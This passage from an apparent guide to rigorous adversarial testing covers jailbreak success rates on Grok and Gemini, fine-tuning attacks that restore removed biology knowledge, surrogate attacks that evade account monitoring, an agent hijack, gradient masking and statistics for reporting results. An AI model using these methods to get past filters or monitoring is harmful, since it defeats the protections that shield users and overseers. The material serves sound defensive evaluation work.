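For Grok, the share of successful combinations rose from 6.3% to 77% with expert guidance and the same access to the model. An attacker's skill can therefore matter as much as some of the assumptions that testers usually record. An attacker without that skill could still afford random search, which found one universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

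The results for Grok and Gemini apply to stronger attackers too, but results with zero successes are harder to interpret. With no successes in 1,000 random trials, the 95% upper limit on the true share of successful combinations is about 0.4%. If those trials were a fair sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations, about 400,000 could still work. The test also excluded attacks that learn from a model's responses, including AISI's. Timm and colleagues therefore call their test a minimum standard and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security.

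### Attacks on the weights as a limit on attacks through prompts

Testers could skip some of the search for clever prompts if attacks that alter the model itself gave a reliable upper limit on what prompts can elicit. As in any worst-case baseline, the best possible attack using the weights would give that limit, but testers have only the attacks they know, which may be weaker.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues checked whether the limit holds in practice. They used 65 versions of the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with eight methods to forget hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the input and six tampering attacks, which changed the model's weights or internal calculations. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing would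 give about 25%.

| Method of forgetting | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, brought back most of the knowledge that had seemed almost gone when the model was tested only through prompts. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 steps. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it left the model barely fluent.

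The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed private attacks that most of the research team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. The limit therefore failed for five models, and it also failed by 4 points for the original model in the table. These failures show only that the tampering attacks weren't the best available, since an attacker with the weights could have used the successful prompt.

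The failure rate for other models is uncertain. Most of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs, eight from each, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independently made models would. All 65 also derive from the same fairly small model.

Tampering results can set a correct upper limit on the success of input attacks and still predict it poorly. For representation rerouting, the tampering result was 38 points above the best input result. The comparison can't show whether prompts are unable to recover most of the knowledge or nobody in the experiment found the right prompt. Gentler forms of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, were better predictors because their results rose and fell with those of the input attacks. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst input attack, the correlation between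 predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

They also tested nine models related to refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. Testers who have the weights should therefore include tampering in the baseline, keep attacking through prompts, and use the higher result. For a closed model, that result covers only the model, not the company's filters or account bans. Someone who steals the weights avoids those protections, but an ordinary user still has to get past them.

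### What a test of one layer misses

Suppose testers send the same 100 harmful requests to each of three layers separately, and 80 get past each one. The number that would get past all three could be anywhere from 40, if each layer stops a different 20, to 80, if every layer stops the same 20. If the layers fail independently, it would be about 51, because 0.8³ = 0.512.

If the testers used a different attack on each layer, the separate results give no lower limit on an attack's success against the whole system, because wording that gets past one filter may set off another. McKenzie and colleagues saw a mild form of this interference. Their staged attack got past the filters, but the added text made the model itself less likely to give a useful answer. The attack succeeded 71% of the time, less often than the simple persuasive attack did against the unprotected model.

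Testing layers separately is still the best way to find a weak layer behind a strong one. If the input filter stops every attack, a test of the whole system shows nothing about the output filter. The company would discover a weakness there only when someone defeated the input filter. Switching off the input filter during testing reveals the weakness earlier and helps engineers decide what to repair.

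Testers remove account monitoring more often than any other layer, because a ban would end the test. OpenAI reports AISI's view that, by the end of their collaboration, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably be banned. This is a reasonable inference, but it wasn't tested with bans switched on. It also applies less to attackers who develop their attacks on another system. The surrogate attack by McKenzie and colleagues needed only 40 queries to the real system for each harmful request, so monitoring would have had far less to detect.

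Tests of separate layers can also miss gaps between them. When AISI tested OpenAI's products from end to end, it found configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without reaching the moderation system, so improving the filters would not have closed those gaps.

CAISI found a similar problem in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers discovered two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI model and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have used this method to control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

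## Checking the series and stating the result

The company's testers now have a success rate for each attacker in their series. Before reporting these rates, they need to check that each one reflects the attacker's advantages and not a fault in the experiment. Common faults leave signs that an outside reader can often spot too.

### A weaker attacker who does better

Suppose the intruder succeeds in 40% of attempts without the detector's weights but only 10% with them. An attacker can always ignore an advantage, so the testers should raise the reported success rate with the weights to at least 40% and find out what is wrong with the attack that used them.

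A frequent cause is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the slope that the attack follows. Suppose the company's model computes a raw value *z* for each connection and converts it into the score *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The slope of this curve is *s*(1 − *s*). When *z* is 20, *s* is only about two parts in a billion below 1, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed slope is then zero, so the attack stays where it started. Traffic that would evade the detector may still exist, and an attacker can look for it by following the slope of *z* instead of *s*.

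Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in models that had no defence. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then attacked them as a compromised ballot printer might. Against three of the models, standard gradient attacks sometimes failed even when they could change the image without limit, because numerical instability had turned the gradients into zeros. Mahmood and colleagues overcame the problem with a loss based on the models' raw outputs.

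Carlini and colleagues recommend several comparisons that can reveal masking or a badly built attack.

| Comparison | Result if the attack works properly |
|---|---|
| Many small steps or one large step | Many steps succeed more often |
| A larger or smaller limit on changes | The larger limit never lowers the success rate |
| Following the gradient or only querying the model | Following the gradient succeeds more often |
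| Attacking the model directly or through a surrogate | The direct attack succeeds more often |
| No limit on changes | Every attempt succeeds |

Researchers still use these checks. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar list to a new training method and reports that the method passes every item. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that direct attacks on an object detector had a strong effect, while attacks prepared on other models had no real effect. Masking usually produces the opposite pattern, but the experiments did not include attacks that query the detector.

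The expected order is weaker evidence when one attack had a small budget. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), gradient attacks on a malware detector succeeded 31.2–37.2% of the time, and two query-only attacks succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time. The paper takes this order as a sign of genuine robustness. But the query-only attacks stopped after at most 5,000 and 3,000 queries, and Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks on image classifiers can need more than 100,000, so a larger budget might have reversed the order.

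Attacks without gradients also tend to do badly against defences that make random choices, so their failure against such a defence doesn't rule out gradient masking. Some defences round off the scores that these attacks rely on, so Carlini and colleagues suggest including at least one attack that uses only the model's final decision.

The fault may also be in the attack software. A search might find a successful input at step 60 and lose it by step 100. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that a standard gradient attack in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last input it reached, even if that input failed and an earlier one had succeeded. Testers can avoid this by checking the input at every step.

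### A sudden collapse

A sharp fall in attack success after a step may mean only that the testers reran an attack that depended on the removed assumption. For every step, the testers should record how they changed the attack and how long they worked on it. If success fell sharply and they didn't change the attack, they haven't properly tested the weaker attacker.

A collapse can also be real. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attacks on defended image classifiers whose weights the attacker couldn't see. Preparing the attack on an attack-resistant surrogate model raised success rates by at most 6.42%, and the best adapted attack succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence. Using a surrogate with a specific defence made the attack less effective against ordinary models. *RobustBlack* concludes that testers have to adapt such attacks carefully to each target. So one failed redesign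 is limited evidence that every other redesign would fail.

### Assumptions removed only on paper

Evaluators sometimes report that the attacker has no access to the weights or training data, even though the attack still benefits from them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful way to check for this in jailbreak tests. It distinguishes the system, requests and judge of success that testers use to build an attack from those they use to measure it. If testers use the same system for both, the attacker had access to the target, and if they use the same requests, the attacker knew the test in advance.

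An attacker who trains a surrogate for the company's detector on the company's own records benefits from the training data. Choosing the best of ten attacks by trying them all on the real detector gives the attacker feedback, an advantage that McKenzie and colleagues' surrogate attack also had.

Testers can leak information too. Someone who spent a month studying the weights will remember which features matter when designing an attack that is supposed to work without access to the weights. The company could give that experiment to colleagues who have never seen the weights, although a difference in skill might then affect the result. Sharing data between the surrogate and the target is easier to avoid, because testers can give each model a separate part of the data, as Carlini and Wagner did.

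When the attacker is supposed to have had no contact with the target, the company can train a second detector in the same way on different records, and the testers can run the finished attack on both. If the attack succeeds 60% of the time on the original and 20% on the new one, it probably relied on something specific to the original, and the testers need to find out how that information got into the attack.

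### What counts as a success

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 chances to produce a harmful answer to each request, while the rival had one. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

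They also sent 160 unaltered requests to the language model Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. With no jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful. That figure may overstate the danger, because many of the requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. But it shows that repetition alone can produce a high rate. Testers should therefore give every attacker in a series the same number of tries, unless that number is the assumption they are removing.

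Errors in judging the answers can create a false difference as well. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second.

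The same problem can arise within a series, because each step may call for a different style of attack. Some jailbreaks add nonsense strings to a request, and the model may give a confused answer that the judge misclassifies as harmful. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from every experiment. The company's testers have an easier task, since they can check whether the complete database reached the outside server and whether the detector raised an alert.

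### How much could be chance

Even a well-run experiment gives only an estimate of how often an attack succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out the usual 95% interval for the difference between two rates. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the measured rates and each experiment has *n* independent trials, the interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 · √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

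Suppose the intruder succeeds 85% of the time with the weights and 75% without them. With 100 trials of each attacker, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the weights may have made no difference. With 500 trials each, it runs from about 5 to 15 points. The testers can calculate before they start that about 250 trials of each attacker would give them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 85% and 75%.

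The formula becomes unreliable when there are few trials or the success rate is near 0% or 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corresponding 95% interval for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 trials. If the attack never succeeds, the interval has zero width, as if the true rate were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and standard software can calculate both.

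An attack that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval common in privacy audits extends slightly further, to 3.6% for the same 100 failures. The number of trials limits what any experiment can establish, and it capped the 1,000-trial privacy audit at an ε of 5.60.

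The company wants to claim that an intruder succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. Three successes in 100 trials are not enough to support this, because the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. Fifteen successes in 500 trials give the same 3% rate but an interval from 1.8% to 4.9%, which just supports the claim for that attack.

Testers can estimate the difference between two attackers more precisely, without running more trials, by giving both the same test items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each item in such cases. Suppose both attackers face the same 100 recorded nights of traffic. Both succeed on 73 nights, only the attacker with the weights succeeds on 12, and only the attacker without them succeeds on 2. The success rates are still 85% and 75%, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 3 to 17 percentage points.

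The two nights on which only the weaker attacker succeeded also show that the testers undercounted the stronger attacker's successes, which the averages don't show. An attacker with the weights could have tried both attacks on a private copy and used whichever worked, so the testers should count 87 successes for that attacker. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as defeated if any attack defeats it. An attacker without a private copy would have to try both attacks on the live network, which would count as two attempts and give the defender a second chance to detect the attacker.

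Related trials provide less information than independent ones. If the testers make ten attempts on each of 50 nights, a quiet night may make all ten easier to detect. Miller found that in one reading test for language models, where many questions concerned the same passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. If the company's standard error grew as much, the interval from 500 trials of each attacker would widen from 5–15 points to about −5 to 25.

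The testers also have to decide what to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items. The company cares about future nights, so it needs the second kind of estimate, which usually has a wider interval.

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility of a better attack, so five thousand trials of a poor attack would produce a very narrow interval around a misleadingly low success rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Readers of a security test should likewise ask how thoroughly the testers searched for attacks.

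### Wording the conclusion

In January 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for testing language models. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what a test was meant to measure. For a security test, this means stating the assumptions granted to the attacker, the effort that went into the attack, the success rate with its interval, and the protections that must hold for the result to apply.

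Suppose the company's testers ran 500 independent trials of each attacker and got the rates from the earlier example with two switches. An overclaiming conclusion might read:

> The detector stops 95% of data thefts, even by sophisticated attackers.

The 95% comes from an intruder who had neither the weights nor any feedback from blocked connections. But blocked connections fail visibly on the company's network, so a real intruder would have that feedback. An accurate conclusion would be longer:

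An intruder with a program on one office computer copied the whole database out unnoticed in 375 of 500 attempts (75%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 79%). The intruder could see which connections the company blocked, but could not access the detector's weights, feature code, threshold or training data, or influence the labels. Two testers worked on this attack for four weeks, and a better attack may exist. When we hid the blocked connections, the rate fell to 5% (3% to 7%). This lower rate depends on keeping the weights, feature code and threshold secret. An intruder who had all three succeeded in 80% of attempts (76% to 83%) without seeing any blocked connections. These results apply to version 12 of the detector.

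The second conclusion shows that the company can't make its original claim, even if it finds a way to hide the blocked connections. It also shows that hiding them would help a great deal, and which secrets the company would then have to protect.

Readers also need to know how much harm one success would do and whether the attacker can try again. If the intruder could try on 30 nights, with a 5% chance each time and no consequences for failure, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. Mahmood and colleagues point out that a 5% success rate, which researchers would normally consider low, could change the result of some elections.

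### When to stop and when to test again

The testers can stop removing advantages once the attacker is weaker than anyone the system is likely to face. An even weaker attacker is worth testing if the company could add a protection that would limit real attackers to that level, or if the testers suspect that one advantage can replace another. The testers can also stop when an attack fails convincingly despite passing its positive controls.

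The testers would need about 1,250 trials of each attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 75% and 70%, and that may be too many to be worth running. If no decision depends on those five percentage points, they should spend the time looking for better attacks.

If the weights leak, the series already includes results for an intruder who has them, so the company can immediately raise the 75% in its conclusion to 85%. Retraining the detector replaces the leaked weights, but an attacker can then use the old weights as a surrogate for the new ones, and nobody has tested that attack. The company needs to test it before going back to 75%.

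After a change in staff access, the testers may need to run only part of the series. If the labelling contractor gains permission to read the training data, they should update the list of who can reach what and run any experiment the change makes relevant. If the company changes the detector itself, all the old rates apply to a system it no longer uses. A company that retrains every month probably can't repeat everything, but it could retest the attacker named in its conclusion each time and run the full series after larger changes. Replaying stored attacks is an easy first check that can reveal a problem, but even if they all fail, an attack adapted to the new version might succeed.

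When someone publishes a new attack method, the testers should first repeat the experiments in which the attacker mostly failed. The new method may raise those low success rates, but it can't make an attacker less capable, so the high rates will stand. The company shouldn't rely on outsiders for this retesting, since Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that researchers wrote about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-evaluated existing defences. NIST staff also see a growing need to monitor AI systems after deployment. Monitoring could help the company notice when its assumptions about attackers' access no longer hold.

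### A checklist for reviewers

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list and a good one could miss some. The same applies to this shorter list, so a reviewer should treat a bad answer as a reason to investigate.

- Can you tell exactly what each attacker wanted, knew, could reach and could change?
- Did the strongest attacker have every advantage that the claim is supposed to cover?
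- Did the attack succeed against an undefended or weakened system?
- Did any weaker attacker do better than a stronger one, overall or on particular inputs?
- Did the testers redesign the attack after each step, with similar effort each time?
- Could the attack have benefited from something the attacker wasn't supposed to have, such as the target's training data?
- Did every attacker get the same number of tries, and did someone check the judge's decisions in each experiment?
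- How many independent trials were there, and do the intervals support the differences that the report emphasises?
- Does the conclusion name the protections it depends on, and does the deployed system actually have them?
- What has changed since the tests?
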